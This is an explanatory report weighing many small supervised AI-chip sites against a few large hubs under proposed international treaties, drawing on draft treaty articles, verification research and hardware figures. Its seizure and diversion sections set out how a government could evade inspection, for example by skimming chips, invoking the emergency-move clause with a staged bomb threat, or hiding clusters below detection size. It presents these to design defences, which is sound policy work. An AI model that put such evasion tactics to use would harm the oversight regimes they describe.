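# Dispersing AI chips across many supervised sites or consolidating them in a few

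## The choice between many small sites and a few large ones

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for training and running artificial intelligence models. Some researchers want an international agreement to cap or halt the training of the most capable ("frontier") models. Many chips would remain in permitted use under such an agreement, and the parties would have to decide whether to keep them in a few large supervised sites or many small ones. A supervised site is a facility that a government declares under the agreement and opens to inspectors and their instruments. Large sites are easier to watch and disable, but small ones give the other parties more time to react if a government breaks the agreement, because that government has more work to do before it can train a large model.

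No such agreement is in force, and no country has tried either arrangement for this purpose. The evidence comes from related subjects: draft treaties, the weight and wiring of the hardware, training experiments, inspection records, criminal cases, commercial costs, the custody of other dangerous goods, and attacks on data centers.

### Chips, racks and clusters

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Newer chips each do more work, so computing capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents. In *AI Chip Sales*, its database of chip shipments, the research group Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says this is an imperfect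 proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

H100-equivalents also don't show how many chips an inspector would have to count. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Meta's site at Los Lunas, New Mexico, reaches 100,000 H100-equivalents with 39,500 Nvidia B300 chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 112,000 Ascend chips but reaches only 81,000 H100-equivalents.

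AI chips sit in servers, computers in which several of them share ordinary processors, memory and network hardware. A common H100 server holds eight. Servers stack in racks, cabinets somewhat taller than a person. Some newer systems link far more chips directly. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 in one rack, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system that connects 384 chips to one another. A cluster is a set of servers or racks on a network fast enough for all the chips to work on one job. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses one or more clusters. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, grew in blocks of about 110,000 chips, according to a company filing cited on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page.

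Training an AI model takes so much arithmetic that developers divide the work among many chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model somewhat behind the frontier even in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A single H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 160 years to do that many. In a training run, each chip processes a share of the data or a slice of the model and computes how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange these corrections before starting the next step. This exchange happens throughout the run, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

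Running a trained model, called inference, requires much less bandwidth between groups of chips than training does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very low-bandwidth connection to the outside. Such a group could still serve text to users, but it could not efficiently join a large training run.

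### Why a cap on training becomes a rule about places

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Inspectors can't measure a run's total FLOP from outside a building, but they can calculate an upper limit by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they spend on the run. To do this, they need to know where the chips are and what they are doing, so they can't calculate a limit for chips in unknown places.

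In this way, a limit on computation becomes a limit on where chips can be located. Scher and colleagues think the approach is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work takes thousands of them. Their draft has governments find the existing chips, consolidate them and monitor their use, and it forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China, is similar at its core. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it as a plan in which each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

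All of this guards against breakout, an attempt to develop prohibited AI before the other parties can stop it. The response window is the time between their detecting the attempt and its success. In the most favourable designs, the parties hold digital keys to one another's chips and can halt them by withholding a key. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that no such switch exists and concludes that the great powers would then comply mainly for the sake of their reputations. On that assumption, protection against breakout depends more on how the chips are physically arranged.

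### The two layouts, and an example

A country can keep its permitted chips in a few large supervised sites (the hub layout) or in many small supervised sites far apart (the dispersed layout). Suppose it may keep 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, either in 10 hubs of 100,000 each or in 1,000 dispersed sites of 1,000 each.

Los Lunas was almost exactly one such hub in October 2026, when it had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table scales Epoch AI's estimates for Los Lunas proportionally, which ignores any extra cost per chip at small sites. The training times assume that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed and that all the chips in a column work as one cluster. The first assumption comes from the notes to *Article V* of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The notes describe it as realistic but optimistic.

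| | One dispersed site | One hub | Whole allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia B300 chips | about 395 | 39,500 | 395,000 |
| Racks of 72 chips | 5 or 6 | about 550 | about 5,500 |
| Power for the computing hardware | 0.87 MW | 87 MW | 870 MW |
| Capital cost | $33 million | $3.3 billion | $33 billion |
| Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
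| Time to train with 10^26 FLOP | 3 years | 12 days | 28 hours |

Dispersed chips still need supervision, because half a dozen racks left alone for two weeks could cross the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A run a hundred times larger would take a small site about three years, but a hub only twelve days. To match one hub, a government would have to combine a hundred small sites, either by moving the chips or by training across the sites over a network. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites of around 5,000 chips might train jointly.

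Many arrangements lie between these two. The European Union's plans include both medium-sized and hub-sized sites. The European think tank interface counts 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and five planned "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. A treaty could keep a few hubs for approved training and use small sites for the chips that only serve users. It could also put all the chips in one hall but restrict the network so that groups of 128 chips cannot pool their work. Inspecting that building would be like inspecting a hub, but training in it would be closer to training across dispersed sites, at least until a government took it over and laid new cables.

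### The example beside today's data centers

By current standards the example country is modest. Epoch AI lists the largest data centers by computing capacity as follows.

| Data center | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 |

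The whole allowance would fit inside Stargate Abilene. A single hub of 100,000 matches Colossus 1 in September 2024, when it was the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since that site's launch. These estimates come largely from satellite images of cooling equipment and from permits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says the underlying power figures are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. It also cautions that a data center does not necessarily use all its capacity for one training run.

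World capacity is harder to estimate. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that happened, the example country would hold about 2% of the total.

A million H100-equivalents is still a serious capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's frontier AI division used about that much at the end of 2025. It is enough to train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

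Epoch AI's database of 99 large sites covers an estimated 46% of the world's deployed capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, according to its *Methodology*. An inspectorate would still have to find the rest, much of which may be in data centers below 100 megawatts. These are less likely to attract news coverage and have a smaller physical footprint. A hub in the example, at 87 megawatts, would fall in this group.

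### Seizure and diversion

A government can break the agreement openly or in secret, and the layouts perform differently in the two cases.

In a seizure, the government openly takes control of the chips on its territory. It expels the inspectors or stops them at the gate, and the other parties know within hours. The important question is then how soon the government can use the chips. Under the hub layout, it has ten working clusters with power, cooling and networking, while under the dispersed layout it has a thousand small ones and needs somewhere to put them together. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. A government with an empty hall ready would avoid most of that delay.

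Diversion is the secret removal of chips from supervision, all at once or in small lots. The response window opens only when somebody notices the loss, so accurate counting matters more than distance. Scher and Thiergart describe a basic method in which inspectors count the chips in each data center and then install cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. If four B300 chips went missing from each of the thousand small sites, no site would lose more than about 1% of its stock, but the total would be 4,000 chips, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To take as many from the ten hubs, a thief would have to remove 400 from each, and a permanent guard is affordable at sites that large.

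A diverter must then house the stolen chips somewhere. The *Article V* notes say that intelligence services can probably locate data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unclear, according to the notes, whether they could locate one with 1,000, and detection is expected to become quite difficult below 100. The diverter would therefore do better to keep the chips in small secret clusters, although this would make training harder.

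### Four criteria that pull apart

Monitoring requires inspectors, cameras and instruments, and it involves disclosing commercial or military secrets. Much of this burden recurs at every site, which favours having a few large ones. Better technology could reduce this advantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it possible to verify rules on data-center AI within a few years, given a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built verification hardware on the premises. The *Article V* notes say that secure mechanisms on the chips themselves might one day make centralisation unnecessary, and use an estimate of two to five years for developing them.

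Seizure risk is the danger that a host government will find it worthwhile to take the chips openly. A government that seizes a hub gets more chips than one that seizes a small site. A hub is also an easier target for the other parties, who might have to destroy the chips of a persistent violator, and the *Article V* notes list this as an advantage of centralisation. How well hubs do on this criterion therefore depends on whether the other parties could and would disable ten sites in time. If not, the hub layout gives the violator a head start.

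Reassembly time runs from the decision to break out until the gathered chips work as one training cluster. It is close to zero for a seized hub. Dispersed chips take longer because they must be removed, transported, installed and tested, but the time shrinks if training across separate sites works well enough that the chips don't need to be moved.

The last criterion is usefulness for legitimate work, because governments are unlikely to keep an agreement that wastes their hardware. Small sites can handle much of the inference, which used roughly half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Permitted training and large scientific jobs fit better in a hub. Owners whose chips move to a hub can keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

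Gan's model gives a rough idea of the tradeoff between the first and third criteria. In it, two rivals pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a secret advance would succeed. The follower's response window, the time it has to catch up, falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the window drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the first day.

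The numbers are illustrative, and Gan does not model where the chips are, assuming instead that a cheating country can use its computing capacity at once. Dispersal would require paying for more inspectors, and it would give the other parties months more to respond only if they noticed when the country began gathering its chips. If they found out once the new cluster was already running, they would have no extra time to respond despite having paid to inspect a thousand sites.

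## What the draft agreements propose

Two published plans describe in detail how governments would find, count and guard AI chips. One is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The other is Plan A, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario they offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under both plans, governments would gather chips into data centers that foreign inspectors can enter. Governments would not spread the chips out to slow a breakout under either plan.

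### Article V of the draft treaty

Article V, "Chip Consolidation", contains the rules on location. They apply to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building form a covered cluster, and so does a single NVL72 rack.

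Under the last test, chips that share a job count as one cluster however far apart they are, so a government can't escape the rules by scattering its chips in sets of 16 and training across them. Article V also forbids governments from splitting a cluster to get under the threshold, or from rotating unmonitored chips among sites.

Every covered cluster must be in a facility that its government has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. Governments have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find their clusters, consolidate them and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments must update it at least every 90 days.

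A register updated every 90 days is too slow to stop a prohibited run. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, about 130 H100-equivalents can reach the treaty's training-run limit of 10^24 operations in that time. Detection therefore depends more on Article VII, which provides for continuous verification at each declared site. The inspectorate can use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to check that the operator described them truthfully.

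To move chips, at home or abroad, a government must give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. This rule constrains a government more when its chips are dispersed. To gather chips from a thousand sites, it has to move nearly all of them, and each truck that leaves without notice is a violation, whatever the chips are for. If the chips are already in a few hubs, the government can seize them without moving any. In an emergency, however, a government may move chips for safety or security and notify the inspectorate "as soon as practicable", so it could use a bomb threat, real or invented, to gain a few days.

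Inspectors must also have physical access. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. In that time, a hub of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit, while a site of 1,000 could perform about 4% of the limit. A hub therefore needs people or instruments on site at all times. An on-call team might be enough for a small site, provided it was alerted immediately.

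Only one clause deals directly with the number of sites. Governments may not keep chips in so many places that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible, and they must consolidate further if the inspectorate requests it. The draft gives no number, so the limit would depend on the inspectorate's staff and equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide. The example country's thousand dispersed sites would exceed that total, while a country with twenty or thirty medium-sized sites would be far below it. Politics could also decide the matter, because the United States and China can each veto the inspectorate's decisions, apparently including a request to consolidate their own chips.

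### Where the 16-chip line comes from

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the treaty's two training thresholds, 10^22 operations for approval and 10^24 for the ban. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. At half that speed, 16 of them manage about 1.6 × 10^16 per second, which gives:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

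The owner of an unmonitored set of chips could pass the approval threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues accept the first risk because models trained with around 10^22 operations have so far appeared harmless.

The drafters also had practical reasons for setting the threshold at 16 H100s. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own them, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the threshold. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce because smaller sets of chips are harder to find. Even so, the drafters think the inspectorate might eventually have to lower it to eight.

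The line would become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 16 chips could do what 144 do today. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient training, including methods for training across many places outside monitored facilities. The restriction is aimed at unsupervised chips, but it would also help a dispersed layout. As long as nobody can train well across distant sites, a government would have to bring dispersed chips together physically to use them for training.

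### Which chips would have to move

Most chips would stay where they are, despite the article's title. Scher and colleagues propose turning existing large data centers into monitored facilities, which their private owners could keep running. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger sites. The table combines what they say about relocation with the training times and deadlines from their appendix on locating chips.

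| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Registration deadline | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Usually stay, with monitoring |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Usually stay, with monitoring |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Borderline: smaller clusters move |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 | Move to a larger site |
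| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Move if the set is any larger |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | None | Stays with its owner |

The two-year deadline is hard to reconcile with Article V, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster. The appendix puts the largest clusters first because they are the most dangerous, are the easiest to find, and hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged process gives governments more opportunities to hide chips. Even 120 days may be too short where the receiving sites have no room, since more data center capacity would have to be built first.

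Owners of relocated chips would still own them and use them remotely. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity as an incentive. The drafters suggest that the US government could take the chips by eminent domain and pay compensation.

The example country's ten hubs would thus remain as they are. Its thousand dispersed sites have 1,000 H100-equivalents each, which is exactly the threshold below which chips must move. A country could still comply with the treaty by keeping its stock in a hundred sites of 10,000 each, which is far from a hub layout.

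Foreign governments also have fewer ways to check small sites for themselves. In the same appendix, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and electricity monitoring as very useful for locating clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more in international verification. At 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and no longer count on electricity data. Verifiers would then rely mostly on sales records, mandatory reports and inspections, which all depend to some extent on the cooperation of the country under inspection.

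### Why the drafters want chips gathered

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for consolidation. In a declared facility, inspectors can confirm that the chips are present and check what they are being used for, or that they are switched off. A few large sites are also easier for other governments to watch, and to disable if a country persists in violating the treaty. This threat is meant to deter violations, since a government that expects to lose its data centers before a training run finishes has little reason to start one.

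None of these measures lengthens the time a government needs to get its chips working together, though the drafters present them as a way to limit breakout. Elsewhere, they estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them. They decide that the extra time isn't clearly worth the loss of every permitted use, and that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, should be enough. Dispersal would delay breakout by far less than a decade, but it would keep the chips in use.

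The drafters' preference for large sites is therefore sound only if other governments would act quickly after a seizure. A hub could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Concentration helps the other parties if they can detect a seizure within hours and disable the hub within a week, but if they would spend two weeks arguing in the Executive Council, the violator could finish the run first.

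Withdrawal rules wouldn't fill this gap, because a government that seizes its hubs has already decided to ignore them. Under those rules, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. For parties that want more protection, Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that the United States and China would install in each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences, and data centers in third countries. They left these out of the treaty text to keep its deterrent measures minimal.

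### Plan A

Plan A has similar inspection rules but a different purpose. Scher and colleagues want to halt frontier training, possibly for decades. Kokotajlo's team wants the United States and China to let it continue at a controlled pace, under a capability ceiling they would raise together, and to delay superintelligence until about 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed co-author, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then trace existing chips using the size and power use of the biggest data centers and the manufacturers' customer records. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", that each side's auditors can inspect.

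Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists the duties an agreement would impose. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would all register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Data centers that train models would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove they run the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. The list sets no minimum size for a site and no limit on the number of sites.

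Kokotajlo's team estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. For the example country, the untraced 1.5% would be 15,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^24 operations in under a day and one of 10^26 in about eleven weeks. Still, Alexander reports that, by the team's calculation, a country that hid 1.5% of its computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, partly because everyone else's models keep improving under Plan A and a small secret project has trouble keeping up.

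That comfort is weaker under a complete halt. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments shouldn't dismantle the chip supply chain, which the commenter thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could then matter a great deal, whereas under Plan A it would bring little strategic advantage. The commenter thought espionage would probably expose such a project, and pointed out that its chips would wear out. If the author is right, slow diversion is a greater threat to the treaty of Scher and colleagues than to Plan A, so having a thousand sites to steal from would be a greater liability under the treaty.

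The two plans also differ in how chips would be used. Under the halt, the permitted chips would mostly run existing models, which small groups of chips can do well even with slow outside connections. Plan A would let large training runs continue, so it needs some large clusters with fast networks. Dispersal would therefore hinder legitimate users much less under the halt, although the halt proposal calls for consolidation most explicitly.

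Continued growth in the number of chips creates another problem for Plan A. After some years there might be ten or a hundred times as many, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart at a much higher speed. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Kokotajlo's answer in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their account of an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. New chips would either carry kill switches that the rival controls or be located in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. He relies on the ability to destroy the chips quickly, as Scher and colleagues do, rather than on the time a government would need to gather them.

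### Whether the verification is ready

The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A depends on tools that don't exist. He points to the project's own assessment of verification, which lists core work on physical inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet in the scenario, governments go from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Friedman also disputes the claim that the system would be "trustless", or able to work even if each side expected the other to cheat. He argues that each government would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes.

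Kokotajlo is more optimistic. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and that verification hardware would raise the cost of a new one by perhaps 0.1% to 1%. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. He concedes in a footnote that the software for halting chips might not be ready in time, in which case governments would use cruder kill switches or make the sites easy to stop by other means. These points answer the worry about cost and part of the worry about timing, but they don't show that the instruments would work against a government determined to cheat.

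The engineering work published so far supports Friedman's view of the current tools, though some parts are well advanced. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, studied devices that copy a data center's network traffic for inspection. Taps on the connections between a data center and the outside world look practical, at less than 0.01% of the data center's cost. Tapping the traffic among the chips inside is harder because there is much more of it, and would probably have to begin gradually. The American think tank IFP still lists building a fully verifiable data center and funding research programmes on verification among the things the United States should do.

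Article VII of the treaty provides a fallback for immature verification technology. If the inspectorate can't get enough assurance about what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Confirming that a hall full of chips draws no power is far easier than establishing what the chips are computing. Under this rule, weak verification reduces users' computing capacity before it threatens the other parties' security. The treaty might also lose support if large numbers of chips stood idle for years.

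Friedman's wider complaint is that he thinks a shared fear of AI doesn't settle the political questions of who keeps the lead or who may inspect military sites. He would begin with narrow steps such as managed access to declared civilian clusters. Another critique, Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, praises the plan but finds that its main weakness is conduct, not technology. Drafting can't resolve such disputes. The treaty text shows that it is possible to write workable definitions, deadlines and notice periods for chips, and it makes the drafters' reasons clear. Only trials at real sites could show whether inspectors could meet the 120-day deadline or catch a government that moved racks between registers.

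### Supervising the chip instead of the site

Scher and colleagues concede that consolidation would matter less if chips had secure built-in mechanisms that reported or restricted their use, because governments could then supervise chips remotely in any location. For now, they see consolidation as the only feasible option short of destroying the chips, because current chips are not secure enough.

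According to Scher and Thiergart, the simplest such mechanism would have a chip send the other parties proof of its location, so they would not have to send an inspector to check that it is in its declared place. This would require less access to data centers than inspections do, but more engineering.

The drafters take their schedule from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The report estimates that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be possible within months. Producing new chips that contain them might then take another four years. Scher and colleagues think engineers could fit them to existing chips in one or two years, provided governments were already tracking those chips. This faster route would therefore take three to seven years in total. In late 2025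 the drafters knew of no significant progress that would shorten it.

The two to five years apply only to a capable state that tries to break the mechanism in secret and would suffer badly if caught. This fits diversion but not seizure, in which the government no longer cares about being caught and can work on the chips openly in its own laboratories. Better chips could therefore make a thousand small sites much cheaper to supervise without making them safe to leave with a government that breaks the treaty. That would still require distance or a kill switch that survives a determined attack.

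Building verification into hardware also has advantages for chip owners. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that it would let users prove they are not misusing AI without revealing other sensitive data. They see demand for it even without a treaty, for example from customers who want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. If that demand exists, chipmakers would have commercial reasons to develop mechanisms that a treaty could later adopt.

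For the next several years, chip-level supervision would add to inspection at each site, not replace it. Owners can decline to install tracking software on the chips they already have, and Scher and colleagues expect that a state could defeat remote checks if nobody knew where its chips were. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring equipment that engineers could in principle assemble from off-the-shelf components and attach to existing hardware. This design keeps confidential data inside the facility, but it also requires access controls, guards and inspections so that nobody can rewire the devices.

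Rules that track buyers are further along. Alexander reports that in January 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, the American government required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to certify how well their customers' customers physically protect the chips. Such rules help establish who has chips, whether the chips are dispersed or consolidated, but they don't reveal when an owner moves them.

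### The case for spreading chips out

Several of these works make arguments for other purposes that also support dispersal. Friedman criticises the idea of keeping data centers deliberately vulnerable in third countries. He argues that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability, because it can tempt governments into seizure, sabotage or a rushed attack during a false alarm. The same reasoning applies to a handful of domestic hubs. If a rival could disable ten sites in one night, both sides would have reason to act first in a crisis. With a thousand sites, a first strike would achieve less and a seizure would take longer to give an advantage, so both governments could wait for better information.

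Cankaya's findings provide a more technical argument. In a hub, a training run's traffic stays inside the building, where taps are hardest to install. If the same run spans a hundred small sites, the traffic must leave each site through its outside connections, where taps are cheap. At the estimated ceiling of 0.01%, taps for a $3.3 billion hub would cost less than $330,000. Even if each of a thousand small sites needed equipment at that price, the total would be $330 million, about 1% of the value of the example country's chips and buildings.

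One contributor to the discussion of *A system overview* proposes treating each cluster as an "island" whose incoming and outgoing traffic must be fully explainable. Links between data centers are hard to secure. If operators insisted on them, inspectors could sample the fibres at random so that nobody knew which one they were checking. Small sites that only serve users would suit this scheme because they need little bandwidth. The scheme would not catch a small site that spent twelve days training a prohibited model on its own.

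Plan A aims to give several countries and many companies comparable AI systems, so that no single company or government dominates. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's team expects that in 2035, under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing capacity. Each company could still keep all its chips in one building. This kind of dispersal protects against a monopoly but does little to slow a government that takes over the building.

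Article V would need few changes to require small sites. The registers, the notice of transfers and the rules on access could stay. The drafters would replace the vague clause about too many locations with a maximum number of chips per site and a minimum distance between sites. Article VII already lets the inspectorate restrict the bandwidth between chips, and could extend that power to the links between sites. Choosing the numbers would be harder, because the right size and distance depend on how quickly a government could truck the chips elsewhere and get them running.

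## How easily AI chips move compared with nuclear material and centrifuges

People who write about AI treaties often borrow from nuclear arms control. Some physical differences make chips easier to keep in place than nuclear material, and others make them harder to track. One person could carry the plutonium for a bomb, while the chips from a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents would fill one or two trucks, and those from a hub of 100,000 would fill between about 45 and 165.

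### Weights and truckloads

An eight-chip H100 server weighs 130 kg, draws up to 10.2 kW and needs only air cooling, according to NVIDIA. Many newer systems fill a whole rack. One with 72 B300 chips weighs about 1,500 kg including coolant, according to the server maker HPE. Lenovo sells a version that draws 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW. It has 18 trays, each weighing 29 kg and holding four B300s and two ordinary processors. The table uses a quarter of a tray as an upper limit for the size and weight of one chip.

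| | One B300 chip | Eight-chip H100 server | Rack of 72 B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 2.5 | 8 | 182 |
| Weight | 7 kg | 130 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Volume | 4 litres | 150 litres | 1,600 litres |
| Power | 1.1 kW | 10.2 kW | 135 kW |
| Cooling | Liquid | Air | 90% liquid, 10% air |
| Price | $42,000 | $250,000 | $3 million |
| Price per kg | $5,700 | $1,900 | $2,000 |

The rack's price comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, quoted in Tom's Hardware (2026). Dividing it by 72 gives the price of one B300. The server's price is based on Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s.

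The H100-equivalents follow Epoch AI's count for Los Lunas. NVIDIA's figures put a B300 slightly lower, at 2.25 H100s. Its datasheet lists 32 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic for the H100 server, and its user guide lists 72 for the eight-chip B300 server. Using that ratio would add about an eighth to the B300 loads below.

The truckload estimates are based on a truck that can carry 20 tonnes in a trailer 13.6 metres long. The packaged B300 server weighs 208 kg and measures about 1.1 by 0.7 by 1.2 metres, so a trailer holds two layers of 38. The packaged H100 server weighs 170 kg, according to NVIDIA (2023), and its package is assumed to be the same size. Each truck is also assumed to carry twelve racks, which leaves two tonnes for packaging.

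| Form of the chips | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers in packaging | 125 servers, 21 tonnes, 2 trucks | 12,500 servers, 2,100 tonnes, 165 trucks |
| B300 servers in packaging | 50 servers, 10 tonnes, 1 truck | 4,940 servers, 1,030 tonnes, 65 trucks |
| B300 racks | 6 racks, 9 tonnes, 1 truck | 549 racks, 820 tonnes, 46 trucks |
| B300 trays without racks or packaging | 99 trays, 3 tonnes, 1 truck | 9,875 trays, 290 tonnes, 15 trucks |

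Transporting the chips would not delay a government for long. To match one hub, it would have to empty a hundred dispersed sites. The racks from each site fill half a truck, so 50 trucks could collect them all, each stopping at two sites. Moving the country's whole allowance of a million H100-equivalents would take about 500 truckloads. Any delay from dispersal would therefore come mainly from disconnecting and reinstalling the racks, which would take much longer than driving them across most countries.

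### A bomb's worth of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, or about half a litre. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, which at 90% enrichment means 28 kg of metal, or about a litre and a half.

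Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but they may still be too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the IAEA should divide them by about eight.

Weapons material has no open market. The closest thing to a price is in a 1993 agreement, under which the United States expected to pay about $12 billion for uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons material, or $24,000 per kg. That is about twelve times the price per kg of an AI rack, even before adjusting for inflation.

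The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
- one to three weeks for pure compounds, such as oxides
- one to three months for material in spent reactor fuel
- three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium

These "conversion times" assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities. They leave out transport and the final assembly of the weapon. The IAEA uses them to decide how soon its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

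Reassembly time could help determine how often inspectors visit chip sites, as conversion time does for nuclear material. A hub is comparable to plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, because a government could misuse it almost at once. Dispersed chips are more like low-enriched uranium, because the government would have to reassemble them before a large training run. Inspectors could therefore visit dispersed sites less often, but only if something else stopped a single site from training a smaller prohibited model by itself.

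### Centrifuges

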